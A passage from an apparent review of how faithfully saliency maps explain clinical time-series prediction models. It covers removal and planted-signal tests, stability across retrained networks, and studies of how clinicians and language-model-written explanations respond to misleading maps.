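The change in the prediction is a better measure of faithfulness than the change in the area under the ROC curve, which also depends on the patients' real outcomes. Jang and colleagues point out that removing a spurious pattern the model relies on can improve its performance. A map that correctly exposed the pattern would then score badly on the area under the curve.

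### Effects that cancel

Jang and colleagues object mainly to removing all the cells at once. Suppose a high lactate adds 0.20 to a patient's predicted risk, a normal creatinine subtracts 0.18, heart rate adds 0.05 and temperature adds 0.04. One map correctly ranks lactate and creatinine first. Removing both lowers the risk by only 0.02, because the two effects nearly cancel. A worse map ranks heart rate and temperature first, but the test scores it higher because removing those two lowers the risk by 0.09.

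Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference, removes cells one at a time in order of importance and adds up the size of every movement:

$$\text{CPD}(X) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \bigl\lVert F(X_k) - F(X_{k+1}) \bigr\rVert_1$$

Here $X_k$ is the record without its $k$ highest-scoring cells, and $F$ lists the probability of each outcome. If we count only the risk of death, the good map in the example now scores 0.38 and the bad one 0.09. A companion measure removes the lowest-scoring cells first, so a smaller total is better.

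On MIMIC-III, the two kinds of test gave opposite answers:

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing the top 10% together (less is better) | Cumulative difference over 50 cells (more is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ExtremalMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

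The second and third rows use the same scores. Removing only the cells that pushed towards the prediction made integrated gradients the best method on the older test, ahead of ExtremalMask. This supports the argument that the older test favours maps whose top cells all push in one direction.

The cumulative measure also nearly reverses Leung and colleagues' ranking. Both teams trained a one-layer gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, to predict death from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data, and both removed 50 cells:

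| Method | Fall in area under the ROC curve, END | Cumulative difference, zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.020 | 0.342 |
| FIT | 0.073 | 0.015 |
| Dynamask | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| WinIT | 0.099 | 0.020 |

Cancellation is probably only part of the reason. Jang and colleagues set single cells to zero, and their integrated gradients use a baseline of zero, so the test measures almost the same thing as the method. The row of lactate values above shows that this similarity alone can swap the order of integrated gradients and WinIT, even without opposing effects.

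The scores also depend on the replacement value. Using averages instead of zeros lowered the integrated gradients score from 0.342 to 0.172. It also reduced TIMING's lead over integrated gradients from 0.024 to 0.005, which is less than half the standard error of either score.

A method can also raise its score on the cumulative measure by alternating cells that raise the risk with cells that lower it, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% and four cells each shift the log-odds by 2, two upwards and two downwards. Removing the two upward cells first lowers the risk to 12% and then only to 2%, because a shift in log-odds changes the risk less when it is already low. Removing the other two brings the risk back to 50%, and the changes add up to 0.96. Alternating the same four cells keeps the risk moving between 50% and 12%, for a total of 1.52. The rule is therefore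 to rank cells by absolute score and never use the sign to order them.

### Three kinds of replacement on five models

Yeo and colleagues made a broader comparison, covering five models and three prediction tasks on each of MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. They removed between 10% and 50% of the recorded events, most important first, and averaged the change in the prediction. Their main test replaces each removed value with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable in time:

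| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Saliency Rescaling | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| FIT | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

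Integrated gradients beat WinIT and Dynamask on all five models. Temporal Saliency Rescaling improved on integrated gradients by 0.003 to 0.013, but for most models that gain is not much larger than the sampling error of about 0.003.

This agrees with what Jang and colleagues found for integrated gradients, and the test here used a more realistic replacement. The versions of WinIT and FIT in this table differ somewhat from the original methods, because the models being explained read lists of events, while the generators that WinIT and FIT normally rely on assume a complete grid. Yeo and colleagues tried several adaptations and kept the one that worked best, which deletes events and uses no generator. The results are therefore weak evidence about WinIT on a filled grid.

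The methods ranked differently under two other replacement rules. When Yeo and colleagues deleted the events outright, Dynamask beat integrated gradients on three of the five models, and on STraTS it scored 0.252 against 0.095. When they replaced each value with the variable's median, integrated gradients, which also used the median as its baseline, overtook the paper's own method, the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder, on four models. Rescaling no longer helped under median replacement, with results within 0.002 of plain integrated gradients on every model.

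The nearest-value rule can also miss important readings when a measurement stays steady. If a patient's blood pressure is low all night, replacing one reading with the next changes almost nothing, so a map scores no better for marking that reading as important.

Keeping the top cells can also give a different result from removing them. To test predictions of death on MIMIC-III, Yeo and colleagues kept only the tenth of events that integrated gradients ranked highest and replaced the rest. With the first transformer, the prediction fell 0.164 short of the original, compared with 0.056 when they kept a random tenth. Integrated gradients did worse than random selection on four of the five models in this comparison. One plausible reason is that its top cells are mostly abnormal values. Most patients survive, and a patient looks sicker to the model without the many ordinary values that support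 a prediction of survival.

The result of a removal test is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement rule, how many cells were replaced and how a random map scored. Anyone choosing between methods should use at least two rules, including one that does not resemble how either method calculates its scores. If the higher-scoring method changes with the rule, the test does not show which method is better.

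### Ten networks, ten maps

Retraining a network from a different random start usually leaves its accuracy about the same but can change its saliency maps much more. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, measured this on 873,710 electrocardiograms, each reduced to one representative heartbeat. They trained ten convolutional networks for each of nine diagnoses, and the mean area under the ROC curve was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. Across twelve saliency methods, maps of the same heartbeat from networks that differed only in their random seed had a mean correlation of 0.52.

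The methods varied widely, with SmoothGrad reaching 0.82 and Guided GradCAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer, reaching 0.29. The mean was only 0.57 even for a normal heart rhythm, where one might expect the networks to rely on the same few segments.

Arends and colleagues treat this as a failure of the maps, citing the principle that functionally equivalent models should have the same attributions. That principle applies only to models that give identical outputs for every possible input. Ten networks with similar accuracy need not be equivalent in this sense, so their maps could differ and each still be faithful to its own network, as with haemoglobin and haematocrit. The low correlation does mean that one network's map can't be treated as a finding about the disease.

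The correlation between whole maps can also hide differences in which measurements matter most. The gated unit from earlier has weights of 0.4 for heart rate, 1.0 for lactate and 0.3 for sodium. Suppose a second unit has the same gates but weights of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.4. Lactate is the most important measurement in the first unit and the least important in the second, yet their gradient maps have a correlation of 0.47 because both are bright at hour 3. On a patient grid, it is better to compare the hourly totals separately from each measurement's share within the hour.

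Unstable maps can be averaged. Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, trained ten networks, averaged their maps and measured uncertainty by the standard deviation across networks. On a set of 200 heartbeats, the five most important time steps overlapped by 57% between single networks and by 82% between ensembles. They also propose blanking out every time step whose standard deviation is above the average for that record. For a patient who developed an infection after surgery, the averaged map marked several stretches of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, but the filter left only the rise around days 12 and 13.

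Most of the gain in stability comes from averaging. If single maps correlate with each other at 0.52, averages of ten maps would correlate at about 0.92, even if no map became more faithful. On simulated data where the right time steps were known, the ensemble's top nine steps included 73.6% of them, compared with 70.3% for single networks. Averaging removes errors that differ between networks, but if all ten maps fill the same column, the average will too. Wickstrøm and colleagues could not have seen this problem, because their series had one variable each.

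The averaged map also has to match the model in use. If the hospital runs all ten networks and averages their predictions, the average of their integrated-gradients maps is exactly the map of that combined model. If it runs only one network, the averaged map also reflects the nine it doesn't run.

### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the trained ones. A parameter-randomisation check tests this by randomising the weights, usually layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing each new map with the original. Arends and colleagues note that on images, some methods gave nearly identical maps after randomisation.

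They ran the check on one network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The correlation with the original map fell for all twelve methods within the first three steps, as fast as the network's accuracy did. It ended near zero for nine methods, but some correlation remained for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative signals) even after every layer was random.

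SmoothGrad was the most consistent method across seeds, and replacing the points it ranked highest reduced the model's performance the most. With 30% of each heartbeat replaced, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.50, no better than guessing. But part of SmoothGrad's map did not depend on the trained weights. That part would be the same in every network of this design, so it may account for some of the 0.82 agreement between seeds. High agreement is more convincing if the map also passes the randomisation test.

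For intensive care models, the randomised network is also a useful control for timing. An untrained LSTM still passes information from early hours through many forget gates, so its maps may assign the most importance to the end of the stay. If the trained network's total importance per hour follows the same curve, the curve probably comes from the network's design.

A method that depends fully on the weights will pass this check, but it can still fail to separate the measurements within an hour. Gradient saliency passes because scrambling the gated unit's weights changes the map, yet the scrambled map still has a bright column at hour 3.

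### Planting a signal in one cell

None of these tests directly measures same-time-step over-weighting. The following procedure is our own proposal, and we have not run it. It combines real patient records with a known answer:

1. Choose one cell, such as lactate at hour 20. In every filled grid, overwrite it with a measured lactate value from another patient, chosen at random.
2. Discard the real outcomes. Label a record 1 if the new value is above the median and 0 if it is below.
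3. Train a new network of the same design on these records, and check its accuracy on patients it has not seen.
4. In those unseen records, swap the planted value for one from the other side of the median and record the change in the log-odds. Then restore it, replace all the other measurements in that hour with another patient's, and record the change again.
5. Compute the saliency maps and measure how much of the planted hour's importance falls on the planted cell.

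The idea has precedents besides the modified datasets of Zhou and colleagues. Baer (2026) provides a Python package, *xaitimesynth*, that adds a localised signal to synthetic series, records its location and scores maps against it. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) also uses synthetic series, and scores the same maps both by removing inputs and by comparing them with the signal's known location. Real records also contain carried-forward values and measurements that rise and fall together, which synthetic backgrounds usually lack.

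Those same properties make it important to overwrite the cell. If we only added a bump to the patient's own lactate, the network could use hour 19 and the heart rate at hour 20 to estimate the original value and subtract it, so both would deserve some importance. A value from a random patient has no connection with the rest of the record, so no other cell helps to predict the label. We also have to plant the signal after filling the gaps, or the pipeline may copy it into later hours.

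Step 4 addresses the main objection to the 2020 synthetic benchmark by showing whether the network itself responds to the other measurements. If it does, a map that marks them as important is correct.

Two numbers summarise the result. Let $R_{i,t}$ be the absolute scores, $p$ the planted feature and $h$ the planted hour. Precision within the hour is

$$P = \frac{R_{p,h}}{\sum_i R_{i,h}}$$

With 28 measurements, an evenly filled column gives 1/28, or about 0.04. The second number is the share of the map's variation that the hour alone explains. With $D$ features, $\bar{R}_t$ the average score in hour $t$ and $\bar{R}$ the average of the whole map, it is

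$$H = \frac{D \sum_t (\bar{R}_t - \bar{R})^2}{\sum_{i,t} (R_{i,t} - \bar{R})^2}$$

$H$ is 1 if all measurements within each hour have the same score. On a 28-by-48 grid, a map with a single bright cell has an $H$ of 0.035.

For a small case, return to the grid of three features and four hours, with the signal planted in lactate at hour 3. Suppose the network's log-odds for one record are 3.0, a probability of 95%. Swapping the planted value takes them to -3.0, and replacing heart rate and sodium at hour 3 takes them only to 2.8. These are four possible maps, with zeros at every other hour:

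| Map | Heart rate, hour 3 | Lactate, hour 3 | Sodium, hour 3 | Precision within the hour | Explained by hour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even column | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Method A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 97% |
| Method B | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 32% |
| Planted cell only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 27% |

Replacing heart rate and sodium changed the log-odds by 0.2, compared with 6.0 for lactate, yet Method A gives those two measurements 60% of the hour's importance. Method A's map is wrong here, and Method B is the better choice. If replacing heart rate and sodium had lowered the log-odds from 3.0 to 0.5, Method A's map would be more accurate, and the developer would need to change the network or its training. A real test would average these figures over many patients, several planted cells and a few random seeds.

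Computing $H$ requires no planted signal, so a developer can also do it on maps from the model in use. A high value there may be correct, because many measurements may matter in the hour when a patient collapses. But if a method's $H$ is also high in the planted test, where the network uses only one cell, its bright columns on real predictions deserve little trust.

A test with one planted cell cannot detect every version of the problem. The whole-row version of Temporal Saliency Rescaling, for example, can mark a single planted cell perfectly. A second run should therefore plant random values in two cells, such as lactate at hour 20 and heart rate at hour 30, and base the label on their sum. The whole-row map would mark four cells instead of two.

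A pass shows that a method can pick out one measurement within an hour, for a network of this design, when the signal is strong, sudden and unrelated to everything else. Real deterioration is usually weaker and spread over several linked measurements and many hours. The network in use also has different weights, learned from real outcomes, and may combine measurements in ways the planted task didn't require. The developer therefore still has to repeat the replacements in step 4 on the model in use, in the brightest hours of its maps. A failure is more informative than a pass, because a method that misses the only cell that matters is unlikely to do better on a harder problem.

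## How a misleading map affects clinicians, and what to show them

Suppose a hospital uses a model whose maps failed the planted-cell test, and the example patient's predicted risk jumps at hour 3. The map scores lactate 1.0, heart rate 0.8 and sodium 0.7, although the model responds only to lactate. The doctor interprets the three highlighted measurements together. High sodium, a fast heart rate and high lactate suggest that the patient is short of fluid, so the doctor orders an infusion and another sodium test. If lactate is rising because the heart is pumping badly, the extra fluid could make the patient worse.

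The sodium value is half a standard deviation above average. If the average is 139 mmol/L and the standard deviation is 5, the value is 141.5 mmol/L, which is normal, and the doctor would probably have ignored it without the map. The falsely highlighted cell adds no information about the patient, but it makes a wrong diagnosis look better supported.

### How published studies read their maps

In *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*, Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026) used transformers and records of 1,519 transfers of critically ill children between hospitals to predict respiratory or cardiovascular deterioration in the next 15 minutes. They checked the integrated-gradients maps by comparing the scores with second-by-second vital signs, and they illustrate the result with one two-year-old. In this child, the scores rose sharply when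 oxygen saturation fell below 94%, and again at each of three spikes in blood pressure. They conclude that the model's internal logic closely matches established clinical thresholds.

A model with no threshold could pass this check. Kapur and colleagues rescale saturation by subtracting 97 and dividing by 6. Suppose a model multiplies the rescaled value by a fixed weight $w$. With a baseline of zero, its integrated-gradients score is 0 at a saturation of 97%, $-0.5w$ at 94% and $-w$ at 91%. The score moves further from zero as saturation falls because the method multiplies the weight by the distance from the baseline.

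A map with same-time-step over-weighting could also pass, because the check only requires the scores to rise when a vital sign changes. They would rise even if every other measurement in that second also scored high. Plotting the scores of measurements that stayed steady while saturation fell would reveal the problem.

Feature rankings are just as easy to accept. In the respiratory model, blood pressure from an arm cuff, earlier cardiovascular events and exhaled carbon dioxide ranked above oxygen saturation. Kapur and colleagues attribute this to the close link between heart and lungs, which is reasonable. But a ranking with saturation at the top would also have seemed clinically reasonable, so this plausibility is weak evidence that the map is faithful.

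They propose alerts that name the measurements behind a rising risk, such as carbon dioxide and saturation, so that a clinician might check the position of the breathing tube. At their chosen threshold, 12.7% of the respiratory model's positive predictions preceded a deterioration, so there were about seven false alarms for each true one. Each false alarm would also come with a physiological reason. They have not tested such alerts on clinicians and call for trials of how people use them.

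Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim from much less data. In *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration*, they report that integrated gradients reveal subtle changes in stroke patients' waveforms before the patients get worse. They had 30 patients and kept a tenth of the data for testing, with no patient in more than one part of the split, so they tested on about three patients. With so few, a highlighted stretch of heartbeat could as easily reflect one person's usual trace as a warning sign.

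Jang and colleagues' interpretation of blood pressure could hide a dangerous fault in the model. For MIMIC-III patients whose survival the model correctly predicted, they say the maps fit the known pattern that lower blood pressure promotes stability. They cite SPRINT, a 2015 trial of intensive blood-pressure control, and Brunström and Carlberg's 2018 review of trials of blood-pressure lowering. Both concern the long-term prevention of heart disease and stroke, mostly in people with high blood pressure. But in intensive care, falling blood pressure is a common sign of shock, and the HiRID definition of circulatory failure includes a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg.

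The patients in those maps may still have been stable, because a blood pressure below the intensive care average can be normal. But if the model treats lower pressure as safer at every level, it will underestimate the risk for patients in shock. A developer who accepts the cited explanation has no reason to look for this error. Developers can test for it by lowering the blood pressure in a few test records step by step, from normal to dangerously low, and seeing whether the predicted risk rises.

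### What clinicians do with an explanation

The largest clinician experiment described here tested explanations that openly showed a fault in the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians in 13 US states saw AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

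Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, a gain that combines the effects of both. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the researchers showed predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

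The clinicians therefore had visible evidence that something was wrong, but it did not keep them from being misled. A sodium cell that the map wrongly highlights would probably be harder to notice, because sodium is plausibly relevant to any very sick patient's condition. This is an inference from images to time series, and from written cases to real patients.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, worked with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor saw 16 computer-based cases, drawn from a set of 24, and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Some cases came with no advice. Others came with the doses that other doctors had chosen, with a dose from an AI system for treating sepsis, or with the AI dose and a simple list of important features.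 The table shows how far the average dose moved from the dose that doctors chose without advice:

| Advice shown | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggested dose significantly changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor test of whether a saliency map influences decisions.

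The doses measure how much the advice influenced doctors, not whether they chose well, because doctors do not agree on the right treatment for these cases. The list of features may also have made some doctors trust the dose more and others less, and the average could hide this. Some doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Bright columns could also do harm by putting a doctor off sound advice.

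More recent experiments also show that the recommendation itself strongly influences doctors. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a physical simulation published in 2025, doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Explanations often fail to counter this influence when the advice is bad. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

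The closest test of saliency maps themselves comes from brain imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might come from practice because the map was always shown last. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

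Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged medical images. The article reports that explaining an AI recommendation might do more harm than good in some situations, because people may find the mere presence of an explanation too persuasive.

A study of insulin dosing shows how an explanation can win doctors' approval without becoming more faithful to the model. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends a dose and lists the ten most important reasons for it. They fit the importance scores to the network's outputs but added penalties for scores that conflicted with medical knowledge. Doctors reviewed the results over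 several rounds, and the team adjusted the penalties until the doctors found the explanations sensible.

The penalties change the explanation but not the dosing network. If the network wrongly lowered the dose when blood glucose rose, a penalty could stop the explanation from showing it. With the system's help, junior doctors' dosing became significantly more accurate, though the recommended dose, rather than the explanation, may account for much of this. Senior doctors' accuracy barely changed, but both groups reported more confidence in their decisions.

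### Should clinicians see these maps at all?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations of single predictions should not be a basis for trusting a model. A heat map shows where the important input was but leaves the reader to guess what the model found there. People tend to assume it found whatever they would have considered important. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather hospitals relied on thorough validation of the model's performance, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

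The same argument applies to patient records. If the map highlights lactate at hour 3, a doctor will probably assume that the model responded to a high value. It might instead have responded to the rise since hour 2, or to the fact that someone ordered the test. Wrongly highlighting a whole column of measurements from the same hour widens the gap between the doctor's explanation and what the model used, because the doctor can choose among several measurements and build the most familiar story from them.

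The best reason to keep explanations is that they can expose faults that validation misses. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of a model trained on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The model could pass validation on records from the same hospital, since the pattern holds there, and then fail in a hospital where priests visit more or fewer patients.

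This example supports giving explanations to auditors, which Ghassemi and colleagues accept, but gives little support for showing maps to doctors at the bedside. An auditor can look through thousands of predictions and rerun the model with an input removed, but a doctor with one patient and a few minutes can't. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were still misled even when the fault was visible on the screen. The present evidence therefore supports Ghassemi and colleagues' objection to using maps at the bedside.

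Bright columns in a saliency map can also mislead auditors. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a 2025 checklist for evaluating explanations, recommends comparing the features that contribute most to correct predictions with those that contribute most to wrong ones. Suppose staff record a priest's visit in the same hours that a patient's blood pressure collapses. A map that overweights inputs recorded at the same time step as an important one will mark the visit as important even if the model ignores it. The auditor might then remove a harmless input, or overlook a real problem among many false leads. The auditor can check whether the model uses the visit by changing that record and rerunning the model.

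### A fluent explanation can come from any map

Some developers now give a saliency map to a language model and ask it to write the explanation. Yeo and colleagues compared this approach with one that uses their dictionary of clinical concepts. For each of 50 intensive care stays, a language model wrote one short explanation from the 75 cells that integrated gradients ranked highest, and another from the five most important concepts and their labels. It also received the full table of the patient's values both times.

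Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared the two texts. A second language model made the same comparison. The figures show how many pairs went to the concepts, how many to the cells and how many were ties:

| Question | Majority of clinicians | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which text reasons better in clinical concepts? | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
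| Which better represents the analysis it came from? | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The clinicians clearly preferred the concept-based texts on the first question, but they agreed very little about individual patients. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the three questions was 0.04, 0.18 and -0.06. Yeo and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how readily each clinician called a tie. When two clinicians both chose a side on the first question, they agreed in 68% of comparisons. But each clinician favoured the concept-based texts most of the time, so their individual totals would produce about 64% agreement even if their choices had nothing to do with the particular patient. They may simply have liked the style of those texts.

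The labels seem to explain much of the preference. When Yeo and colleagues removed the concepts' names and descriptions, the language-model judge preferred the concepts in 24 pairs and the cells in 23 on the first question, with 3 ties. When they instead had a language model group the integrated-gradients cells into its own concepts, the judge preferred the grouped cells by 39 to 11. The clinicians did not take part in these two comparisons, so the labels' effect on them is unknown.

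The third question is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers only whether the text matches the map or the list of concepts, not whether either matches the model. A text that perfectly described a map with a false column would do well on it. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model's medical knowledge lets it write fluent explanations from any source, and that a good explanation may not reflect the model's reasoning.

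In one of their examples, the language model was given a map of attention weights and wrote that a temperature of 36.06°C at hour 47 was "suggesting early hypothermia", though doctors usually diagnose hypothermia below 35°C. The map had marked that cell, so the language model produced a medical explanation for it. Given the example patient's map, it could just as easily describe a normal sodium of 141.5 mmol/L as a sign of early dehydration.

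### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tests how clinicians respond to a map that overstates the importance of measurements taken at the same time step as an important one. They vary whether an explanation is present, whether the model is biased, or how the explanation looks. For example, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares three formats among 101 radiologists: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, and a diagnosis with written reasoning.

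In the insulin study, He and colleagues asked three endocrinologists to judge whether the reasons listed in the explanations for 40 cases were medically correct. The endocrinologists rated the original and final versions without knowing which was which. Their ratings measure plausibility and do not show what a doctor would do with a wrong explanation.

The planted-cell network from the previous section could be used to test how a misleading map affects clinicians, because its correct map is known. All the clinicians would see the same record and the same risk. Half would also see Method A's map, which marks heart rate and sodium as well as lactate, and half would see Method B's, which marks almost only lactate. The researchers would ask each clinician which measurement raised the risk and what they would order next. Any extra sodium tests or fluid ordered by the first group would be a direct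 measure of the harm.

Eye tracking could show whether those clinicians had looked at the map. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues used it in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), where 19 intensive care doctors in a hospital simulation suite received safe or unsafe advice with four types of explanation.

### What the display should state

Until someone runs such an experiment, advice on displays has to rest on the known failures of the maps. Each failure leads to a particular misreading, and a short statement on the screen can address it. For the example patient, the statements might read as follows, with invented figures:

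| What to state | Example | Misreading it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction explained | "Rise in the predicted risk of death, from 10% at hour 2 to 60% at hour 3" | The map describes the patient's total risk |
| The reference values | "Compared with this patient's results at hour 2" | A dark cell means a normal result |
| Which cells staff measured | Solid cells for measured values, hatched cells for filled-in ones | Six copies of one lactate result are six blood tests |
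| Stability | "Lactate ranked first in 9 of 10 retrained networks" | The ranking is a fact about the disease |
| What the method can separate | "Reliable for the hour only" | Sodium contributed to the rise |

The last statement matters most for bright columns, and a caption may not be enough to convey it. Clinicians who miss that a heat map highlights bone when the question is pneumonia could also miss small print under a colourful grid. When a method has failed the planted-cell test, removing the colours within each hour is safer than printing them with a warning. No experiment has compared these two displays, so this too is an inference.

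A display that scores only hours can still be useful. It could show one bar per hour, with the patient's results underneath in ordinary units, and this message: "The predicted risk rose mainly because of results recorded at hour 3. This method cannot show which result was responsible." The doctor would then see a lactate of 5.5 mmol/L next to a sodium of 141.5 mmol/L and could judge both without a misleading score on either.

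Alerts that name a measurement need a stricter rule, because they leave out the rest of the map. The system should name a measurement only if the method has passed the planted-cell test and replacing that measurement noticeably lowers this patient's predicted risk. Kapur and colleagues' model takes under 60 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary laptop, so running the second check on each of its 18 vital-sign inputs would take about a second. If no single replacement lowers the risk much, the alert should give only the time of the change.

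Any written explanation should come from a fixed template that gives the measurement, its value, its time and whether it raised or lowered the risk score, because a language model may add a diagnosis that neither the map nor the prediction supports. If a hospital also wants a language model to summarise the patient's record, the display should keep that summary separate from the explanation of the risk score and label it as a chart summary.
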